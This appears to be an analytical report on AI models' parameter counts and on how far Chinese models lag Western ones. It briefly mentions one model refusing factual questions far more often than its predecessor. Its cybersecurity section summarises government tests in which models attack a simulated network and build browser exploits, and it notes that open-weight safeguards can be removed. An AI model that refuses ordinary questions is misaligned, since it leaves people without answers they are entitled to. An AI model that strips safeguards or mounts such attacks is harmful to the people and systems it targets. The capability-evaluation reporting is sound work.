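Parameter count is an unreliable guide to a model's capability, although developers usually announce it with an open-weight model and people often take a bigger number to mean a better model. In 2026, three Chinese models gained ten or eleven points on the Intelligence Index without getting bigger, and a fourth came within a point of a model about sixty times its size. Size still matters, mainly for how many facts a model can recall.

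### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses every parameter to produce every token. Most large models now instead use a mixture of experts, which splits much of each layer into many smaller networks, the experts, and uses a small routing network to pick a few of them for each token. The way the experts divide the work emerges during training and seldom follows subjects such as law or medicine.

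Inkling, Thinking Machines' first model, is a typical example. According to the researcher Sebastian Raschka, it has 66 layers, and the first two are dense. In each of the others, a token passes through two experts that always run and six chosen from another 256, or about 3% of the experts. Other parts of the model run for every token, so the active share of all the parameters is higher, at 4.2% (41 billion out of 975 billion).

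The table shows the total and active parameters of some current models, in billions.

| Model | Total | Active | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 | 27 | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 | 40 | 5.3% |
| Tencent Hy4 Preview | 770 | 49 | 6.4% |
| Amazon Ergo (US) | 1,100 | 55 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2,400 | 95 | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | about 50 | 1.8% |

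Moonshot didn't disclose K3's active parameter count when it launched the model. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimates it at 50 billion and notes that K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token.

A model's total parameter count determines how much memory a host needs to hold it. The active count determines most of the computing for each token, and so affects speed and serving cost. Qwen 3.8 27B has about a hundredth as many total parameters as K3 but more than half as many active ones.

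Published totals for the same model can differ slightly. Z.ai gives 744 billion parameters for the GLM-5 family, but the file it published for GLM-5.2 contains about 753 billion, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Extra layers that speed up generation may explain some of these gaps. Tencent, for example, lists the 3.8 billion parameters in such layers separately from the 295 billion in its Hy3 model.

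### The 27-billion-parameter model that scored 52

Qwen 3.8 27B, which Alibaba released on 14 August, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Willison, 2026). It tied with GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point behind both GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters as Qwen, and the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 60 times as many.

The score of 52 comes from version 4.1.1 of the index, with the model at its highest effort setting. The same weights scored 44 at medium effort, 43 at low and 35 with reasoning turned off, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*.

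The gap between Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro widened on harder versions of the index. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3, V4 Pro scored 36 and ranked fifth among open-weight models. Qwen wasn't in the top five, so if the firm had tested it by then, it scored 36 at most. V4 Pro scored 23 on version 5.0.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813の知能、性能、料金の分析*, a Japanese-language page. Qwen scored 20 on version 5.0.2 (Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*). Those two versions use different releases of one coding test, but Qwen scored 5.6% on both releases. The gap grew from one point out of 53 to three out of 23, which is still small given that Qwen is a sixtieth of the size.

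GLM-5.2 has no published total on version 5, but Artificial Analysis has run it on most of the same tests. The table compares the two models on the seven tests where both have scores. Qwen's scores come from Artificial Analysis, and GLM-5.2's come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2*. The first row is an Elo rating, based on head-to-head comparisons of the models' work.

| Test | Weight in version 5 | Qwen 3.8 27B | GLM-5.2 |
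|---|---|---|---|
| Long office tasks (AA-Briefcase) | 15% | 1391 | 1225 |
| Business software (AutomationBench-AA) | 5% | 48.2% | 28.4% |
| Professional documents (GDP.pdf) | 5% | 16.4% | 10.4% |
| Terminal work (Terminal-Bench 4.1) | 10% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Factual accuracy (AA-Omniscience) | 10% | 17.3% | 21.1% |
| Avoiding wrong guesses (AA-Omniscience) | 5% | 71.4% | 74.1% |
| Academic questions (HLE-Diamond) | 10% | 15.3% | 17.7% |

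The small model, Qwen 3.8 27B, is ahead on the agent and document tests, and the large one, GLM-5.2, is ahead on the knowledge tests. GLM-5.2 may trail on documents partly because it can't read images. With the weights and the Elo conversion formula from Raschka (2026), these seven results are worth 17.3 index points for Qwen and 15.1 for GLM-5.2. The same method gives 20.0 for all of Qwen's results, which matches its official score. To tie, GLM-5.2 would need about five points from the remaining three tests, where Qwen got 2.7. That is possible, since GLM-5.2 scored 20.9% on an older version of the physics test and Qwen scored 5.4%. So Qwen has probably kept up with GLM-5.2 on version 5, while falling a little further behind DeepSeek V4 Pro.

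These comparisons seem less surprising when we count only active parameters. Qwen 3.8 27B uses 27 billion parameters for each token, GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion and V4 Pro uses 49 billion, so the two larger models do only about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much computing per token as Qwen.

### How models improve without growing

Z.ai's last three flagship models are nearly the same size. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GLM-5.2 eleven points above GLM-5.1 on version 4.1 of the index. GLM-5.3 followed in August with the same 753 billion total and 40 billion active parameters, and scored 60, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.2 had 53 at the time. SemiAnalysis notes that both models use the same base model, so the gain came from later training. GLM-5.3 matched the score of Kimi K3, which has nearly four times as many parameters.

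DeepSeek and Moonshot made similar gains. The July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash had the same architecture as the April version and scored ten points higher. This put it six points ahead of April's V4 Pro, a model more than five times its size (Artificial Analysis). In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored eleven points above K3 with the same number of parameters.

Much of this improvement comes from post-training. A developer first pretrains a base model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Post-training then includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program and the training strengthens whatever led to success. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Qwen 3.8's scores rose during reinforcement learning. This stage changes the values of the parameters but not their number.

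Longer reasoning also raises scores. On version 5, turning reasoning off cuts Qwen 3.8 27B from 20 to 10 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 23 to 13. The extra reasoning raised Qwen's output over the whole index from 37.5 million tokens to 128 million.

Pretraining itself depends on data and computing power as well as size. NVIDIA's description of DeepSeek V4 Pro says DeepSeek pretrained the V4 family on more than 32 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token:

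6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training the 1.6-trillion-parameter model took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Training on the same text with all the parameters active would have taken about 33 times as much computing. Epoch gives no estimate for GLM-5.2 or Qwen 3.7 Max, so for many Chinese models outsiders know the size but not how much computing went into training.

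New methods can get more out of the same amount of computing. Moonshot said K3's training produced about 2.5 times as much improvement for a given amount of computing as its predecessor's. It credited better data and training recipes, a sparser mixture of experts and two changes to the architecture. One of these changes lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers, instead of adding up all their outputs equally as the usual design does. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, a model with this change matched a standard one while using 20% less training compute.

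Outsiders can rarely tell why one model scores higher than another. Raschka points out that a difference in score can't be attributed to a particular design choice, because data, post-training, tools and reasoning settings all affect the result.

### Scaling laws and the Densing Law

The belief that bigger models are better has a sound basis. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, training data and computing grow. They called these relationships scaling laws. In 2022 DeepMind refined them by training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, as *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) recounts. The fitted formula has this form:

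error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because language is partly unpredictable. DeepMind estimated the other four values (A, B, α and β) from its experiments. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term, so a big model trained on too little data still has a large error from the third term.

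DeepMind showed the effect with two of its own models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same amount of computation, and it beat Gopher on most tests. So it was already known in 2022 that a smaller model could beat a larger one. The formula also covers only how well a model predicts text, and success at coding or office work depends heavily on what happens after pretraining.

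Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing later measured how quickly small models were catching up. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to perform equally well. If a 27-billion-parameter model performs like a 270-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 10. The researchers found that density doubled about every three months. *Condensing Law of Security Information* gives a figure of 3.3 months, based on 29 open-weight base models. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance falls to about a twelfth in a year.

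The trend fits the Qwen and GLM case only if one counts active parameters. GLM-5.2 has 28 times as many total parameters as Qwen 3.8 27B. That is 4.8 doublings, which would take about 16 months on the trend, but Qwen came out two months after GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 has 1.5 times as many active parameters as Qwen, a gap that would take about two months to close at the same rate. The close match is partly luck, since the trend is an average over base models on older tests.

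### Where size still matters

Among models of the same generation from one developer, larger ones usually score higher, though sometimes only slightly. Thinking Machines' Inkling has 975 billion parameters and Inkling Small has 276 billion, yet they scored 41 and 40 on the index in July. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has more than five times as many parameters as V4 Flash and scored four points higher in April. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gave Alibaba's dense 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model 42 points, the same as the 122-billion-parameter version (10 billion active), and gave the 397-billion-parameter version 45.

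Size seems to have helped most when developers made a large jump. Z.ai more than doubled the size of its model for GLM-5 and took the lead among open-weight models, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. At the end of April 2026, the three best open-weight models all had at least a trillion parameters (Artificial Analysis (2026)). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 13 points higher than K2.6, which had one trillion. Moonshot also changed its methods and data, so the gain can't all be attributed to size. Larger models don't always score higher. On version 4.3, Qwen 3.8 Max scored 40 with 2.4 trillion parameters, and GLM-5.3 scored higher with less than a third as many.

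Factual knowledge follows size much more closely. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) reported that the larger Inkling answered 40% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly and the smaller one 31%. The smaller one did as well or better on science and coding tests. Kimi K3 scored 46% on AA-Omniscience, up from K2.6's 33% (Artificial Analysis), although it guessed wrongly more often when it didn't know the answer.

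AA-Omniscience also has an overall score, which is negative when a model gives more wrong answers than right ones. In April, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored -10 and V4 Flash scored -23 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That month, Qwen 3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at medium effort on the whole index but scored -42 on AA-Omniscience, compared with -10 for GPT-5.

Bojie Li (2026) offers an explanation in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. A model can learn to reason more efficiently, but it can't work out from general principles the year an obscure bridge opened, so it has to store the answer. Even if it can narrow the date to a few centuries, identifying the exact year takes about nine bits, and earlier experiments suggest that a model stores roughly two to four bits of factual information per parameter.

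Li tested how factual knowledge varies with model size, using 1,400 questions that ranged from common knowledge to obscure facts such as the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, a tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Size explained 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters did (67% of the variation compared with 41%), presumably because any of the experts can store facts.

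On GPQA-Diamond, a reasoning test of graduate-level science questions, size explained only 52% of the variation in scores. Models of the same size improved by about two points a month, so a 33-billion-parameter model would score about 24 points higher than one of the same size released a year earlier. On Li's factual questions, models of the same size improved by about 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had followed the Densing Law, they would have improved by about 1.3 points a month.

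The way Li sorted the questions may exaggerate the link with size. Li used six models of increasing size and dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, which favours questions on which bigger models do better. Results on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall that OpenAI developed independently, give some reassurance. Size explained 90% of the variation in scores on that test, though Li could compare only ten models.

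The advantage matters most when a model has to answer from memory. A smaller model that can search the web or read the company's files can look up facts it doesn't store, but this takes more steps and input tokens.

### File size and cost

A model with more parameters isn't always a bigger download, because developers store parameters at different levels of precision. The size of the file is roughly

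number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 bits per byte.

Willison (2026) recorded the parameter counts and download sizes in the next table. The last column is the average number of bits per parameter, calculated from those two figures.

| Model | Parameters | Download | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1.51 TB | 16.0 |
| Hy4 Preview | 770 billion | 1.56 TB | 16.2 |
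| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August | 1.7 trillion | 0.89 TB | 4.2 |
| Hy3 | 295 billion | 0.60 TB | 16.2 |
| Hy3, 8-bit copy | 295 billion | 0.30 TB | 8.1 |

Kimi K3 has 3.7 times as many parameters as GLM-5.2, but its download is only 3% larger because Moonshot stores most of K3's parameters at 4 bits each, while Z.ai published GLM-5.2 at 16. At 16 bits, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-5.2 but a much smaller file, because DeepSeek mixes 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. Moonshot also used 4-bit storage in 2025 for Kimi K2 Thinking, whose trillion parameters take up about 594 gigabytes (Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally*).

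The same model can also come in files of different sizes. Thinking Machines published Inkling in both 16-bit and 4-bit form, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Qwen 3.6 27B is a 55.6-gigabyte download, but Willison ran it from a 4-bit copy of 16.8 gigabytes. So a buyer can't tell from the parameter count alone how much memory a model needs.

Parameter count doesn't predict cost per task any better than it predicts capability. In the July results, GLM-5.2 cost eight times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has twice as many parameters. On version 5, Qwen 3.8 27B, with a sixtieth of DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameters, costs twice as much per task ($3.53 against $1.77). The $1.77 is at DeepSeek's peak prices. At off-peak prices, Qwen would cost about four times as much as DeepSeek.

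Part of the reason is that the small model saves less computing than its size suggests. Multiplying active parameters by output tokens gives a rough measure of the computing needed to generate the answers. Qwen used 27 billion active parameters for 128 million tokens and V4 Pro used 49 billion for 119 million, so Qwen needed about 59% as much. The other part is that Alibaba charges less than DeepSeek for new input ($0.50 against $1.32) and output ($3.00 against $3.96), but more for cached input (about $0.10 against $0.04). Both models process roughly a hundred times as much input as output, and most of that input is cached. A buyer who runs the small model on a laptop avoids Alibaba's prices.

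### The unknown sizes of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts for their flagship models, and outsiders can't count the parameters without downloading the weights. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, citing competition and safety. The most common rumour is that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI has never confirmed this.

Outsiders can try to estimate a model's size from its speed and price, but the result depends on guesses about the provider's chips, its software and how many requests it handles at once. Li puts the uncertainty at a factor of two or more. Li instead estimates a closed model's size from its score on the factual questions, which gives about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 (plausible range 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion) and about 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 (1.1 trillion to 11.2 trillion).

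Li also estimates the sizes of several Chinese models whose actual sizes are public. The estimates for GLM-5.2 (about a trillion parameters, against an actual 753 billion), MiMo-V2.5-Pro (1.4 trillion against one trillion) and MiniMax M3 (313 billion against 428 billion) are within a factor of 1.4. But the estimate for the preview of Tencent's Hy3 is 1.4 trillion, nearly five times the finished model's 295 billion, which is also below the estimate's stated range, starting at 433 billion.

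Refusals also distort the estimates. Without reasoning, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 1.3 trillion parameters, but for Opus 4.8 it is only 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 refusing to answer far more often, and treats such figures as lower limits. Specific parameter counts for closed models therefore deserve little weight, even when they come from a careful method. Rumoured counts are also seldom labelled as total or active parameters, which differ by a factor of 16 to 56 for the mixture-of-experts models in the first table.

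## How far behind are the Chinese models?

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model on sale, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best Western models on a general measure of ability. Other estimates from 2026 range from two to eight months, mostly because they use different tests, dates and groups of models.

### Points and months

A gap in points is the difference between two scores on the same test. A gap in months, or lag, is the time since the stronger group first had a model that scored as well as the weaker group's best model does now.

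*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level on 1 September, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's weights, and would be 52 days if counted to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling it.

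When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, the leading score rose and the gap in points widened immediately, but the lag didn't jump because it was still counted from 1 September. The lag grows by one day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, even if no Western company releases anything.

The lag is also a rough estimate even when the scores are reliable, because a small change in score can change it a lot. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-5 has 150.00. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, eight months after GPT-5, had 149.94 in Epoch AI's table from May. With a tenth of a point more, it would have passed GPT-5, and its lag would have been measured from a later model, released up to three months after GPT-5.

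### General estimates

Raschka's figures compare open-weight models with publicly available closed ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. So the Chinese open-weight leader was about three months ahead of the American one.

Epoch AI made a similar comparison on the ECI for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months and the gap averaged 8 points, with a plausible range of 7 to 11 points.

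The four-month estimate depends heavily on the definition of "clearly better". Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and applied a lenient rule, counting an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, but its plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3 included GPT-5.5's 158.2. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

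Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. It treats two models as level if they are within one ECI point of each other. Epoch says the gap closely resembles the one between open and closed models.

The two averages are not that close, though. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. The averages differ partly because the best open model was sometimes American. In mid-2024, for example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 128 on the ECI and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 125. The rest of the difference may come from the rule for counting two models as level. By 2026 the difference between "open" and "Chinese" had mostly disappeared. In Epoch's May table, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max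 preview scored 150.2, slightly below Moonshot's open K2.6.

Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can finish. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long a skilled person would need, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In September, Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag is

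5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on this measure, which would put a comparable open model at about seven hours. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. Mozilla also found that the open models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If so, the lag was shrinking, and the 4.4-month estimate applies to only one point in that period.

Lambert puts the lag at three to five months, which fits most of these figures.

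### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), finds longer lags. It runs the open-weight models on servers it rents.

CAISI's method comes from school testing. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them. On CAISI's scale,

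chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400)),

so 400 points more ability means ten times the odds of solving any given task. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties together, giving equal weight to each of its subject areas. A model can then have an overall rating even if it hasn't taken every test.

On 1 May, CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of the tests were not public. It rated GPT-5.4 mini at 749, V4 Pro at 800, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of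 the time.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking and other cybersecurity work, it matched Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

The US and British governments both publish cost comparisons alongside their ability scores, and the results depend on which American model they choose. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was about as good and no more expensive per token. Counting only tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and the difference ranged from 53% less to 41% more across all seven. CAISI used DeepSeek's full launch prices, but at the 75% discount customers were then getting, V4 Pro would have been 65% to 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini. The price changes of July and August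 would have altered the result again.

CAISI's opinion of DeepSeek's costs had changed too. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in both cost and performance. Two months later, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but still behind the leading American models.

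### Cybersecurity

Governments pay particular attention to how far Chinese models lag in cybersecurity, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The lag is roughly the time defenders have to fix their systems before attackers get a model as strong as today's best closed ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each task. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

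AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 Pro and was not among the strongest models at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has fewer tests of this kind and because a model can get stuck on a long attack for reasons that have little to do with hacking skill.

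AISI estimated an overall gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It warned that the narrower gap could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match the big jumps that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

AISI's cost comparison favours the Chinese models far more than CAISI's does. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. AISI compared each Chinese model with an older American flagship of similar skill, whereas CAISI compared V4 Pro with a small, cheap American model. Buyers who want that level of ability could choose either kind of American model, so CAISI's comparison is closer to the decision they face.

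Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the strongest American models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on average, K3 reached step 17 of the network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. On a test of building attacks against Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 gained full control of the program in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20. The institutes described these results as preliminary.

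GLM-5.3 followed in August. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, ranked it first among open-weight models on a cybersecurity-only version of the ECI. Its score matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This October estimate is the longest recent lag for a leading Chinese model on cybersecurity, but it is still within the range AISI measured in 2025.

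Anthropic described a shorter delay. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without help, and GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, about four months before GLM-5.3. This doesn't contradict the six to seven months, because GLM-5.3 could have the same kind of ability and still score lower. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its article argues that Z.ai released the model with inadequate safeguards.

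### Why the estimates differ

The table lists the main estimates.

| Estimate | Date or period | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo with closed models, general ability | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Open with closed models, general ability | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
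| Epoch AI | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Chinese with American models, general ability | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open with closed models, task length | 4.4 months |
| Lambert | 2026 | Open with closed models | 3 to 5 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five areas | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, general ability | About 6 months |
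| AISI | July 2026 | Open with closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Some of these estimates measure the lag on the day a model came out, and others average it over every day in a period. The average is normally longer because the lag grows between releases. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. If no other Chinese model passed it in the meantime, it was 194 days behind by 3 November, the day before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights and the lag dropped to 64 days. Averaged over every day from 27 July to 3 December, the lag was about 129 days, or a little over four months. Raschka's estimate of 64 days and Epoch's of four months could therefore both be right.

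The measured lag depends at least as much on the choice of tests as on the date. Several organisations tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and each lag below starts from the release of the older American model that the Chinese model matched.

| Tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own results | About 2 months | 2 months or less (coding) |
| AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
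| AISI, attack on a company network | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | – | About 4 months |
| CAISI, all areas | 8 months | About 6 months |

The developers' own tests show the shortest lags, which may mean that public tests overstate how good their models are. The lags are longest on long tasks and on tests that include unpublished tasks.

The lag also varies by skill. In Mozilla's summary of results for Kimi K3, most of them from the companies' own tests, the model is ahead at building websites and almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol at terminal work (88.3 against 88.8). It trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work, which means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. An earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, managed to find several facts in a million-token text 41% of the time, compared with 89% for Gemini 3.1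 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

K3's results were mixed even on the benchmarks Moonshot chose to report. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement of the model. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It was ahead of the best Western model on some tests and some way behind on others, and a single figure for the lag averages over these differences.

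Most of the estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released to the public. Raschka points out that the developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April only to selected organisations, gives some idea of the effect. In CAISI's tests it earned 57% of the possible points for building attacks on Chrome's engine, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best public models in that report, and 21% for GLM-5.2. Counting private models would make the lag longer, although Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too. This doesn't matter to buyers, who can only buy public models, but it means that comparing public models understates how far ahead American research is.

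### When the index changes

Gaps in points can also change when the test is revised. Between versions 4.1 and 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5 fell from 60 to 50 and Kimi K3 fell from 57 to 44, so the gap doubled from 3 points to 6 although neither model had changed. K3 had 95% of Fable 5's score on version 4.1, the figure emphasized in the blog post with that title, and 88% on version 4.3.

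Harder tests tend to produce larger gaps between models, because a test can't show which of two models is better if both answer nearly every question correctly. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both scored between 95% and 100% on three sets of school competition maths problems, and Mythos Preview's average lead was 0.1 of a point. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, Mythos Preview scored 80% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. Adding PortBench to an index of the three maths tests, with equal weight for each test, would widen the gap from 0.1 of a point to almost 10 points.

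Replacing the old tests with harder ones is reasonable, since the old ones no longer distinguished the best models. But because the tests changed, the increase in the gap from 3 points in July to 6 in September does not mean the Chinese model fell further behind.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap is harder to interpret. In October it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 58 for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5. In December, reports put it 11 to 12 points behind the leader, but by then Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5 of the index, and Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

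The December gap has two parts:

gap = (Opus 5.5's lead over K3.1 Pro on version 5) + (the new leader's lead over Opus 5.5 on version 5).

Any difference between the first part and October's 3 points comes from the new test, and the second part comes from the new rivals. Calculating the exact split would require Opus 5.5's score on version 5, but other pairs of models give a rough idea of how much a new version widens a gap. The move from 4.1 to 4.3 doubled the gap between K3 and Fable 5. The move from 4.3 to 5 widened the gap between K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 1.2 times, from 19 points to 23. At those rates, the 3 points between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 would have grown to between 3.6 and 6.

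That leaves about five to eight points for the new rivals, so they probably account for more of the December gap than the new test does. This is only a rough guess, because a new test could suit one model unusually well.

The Progress Index allows comparison over time because its scale doesn't change between versions. By Raschka's figures, the best closed models scored about 323 in early June, about 337 at the start of September and 368 on 3 December. The leading score rose about 14 points in the first twelve weeks and about 31 in the next thirteen. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the best score from the start of September, and then the Western companies made an unusually large advance.

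### The lag since 2023

The next table shows how long Chinese developers took to match some well-known American models. Epoch's dates come from its ECI tables. For the other rows, Raschka gives the lag in days, and the American model's release date is calculated by subtracting that lag from the date the Chinese weights were released. For R1 and K3, this gives the dates OpenAI released o1-preview and GPT-5.5, respectively.

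| American model | Released | Chinese model that matched it | Date | Lag | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | The first to pass it | May 2024 | 14 months | ECI |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | Progress Index |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | About 9 months | ECI |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | About 8 months | ECI |
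| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | Progress Index |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Progress Index |

The lag is clearly shorter than it was in 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. It has varied since then. R1 arrived only four months after o1-preview, and many people concluded that China had nearly caught up. But Chinese developers then took about nine months to pass o3. Epoch AI noted around the end of 2025 that no Chinese model had yet done so.

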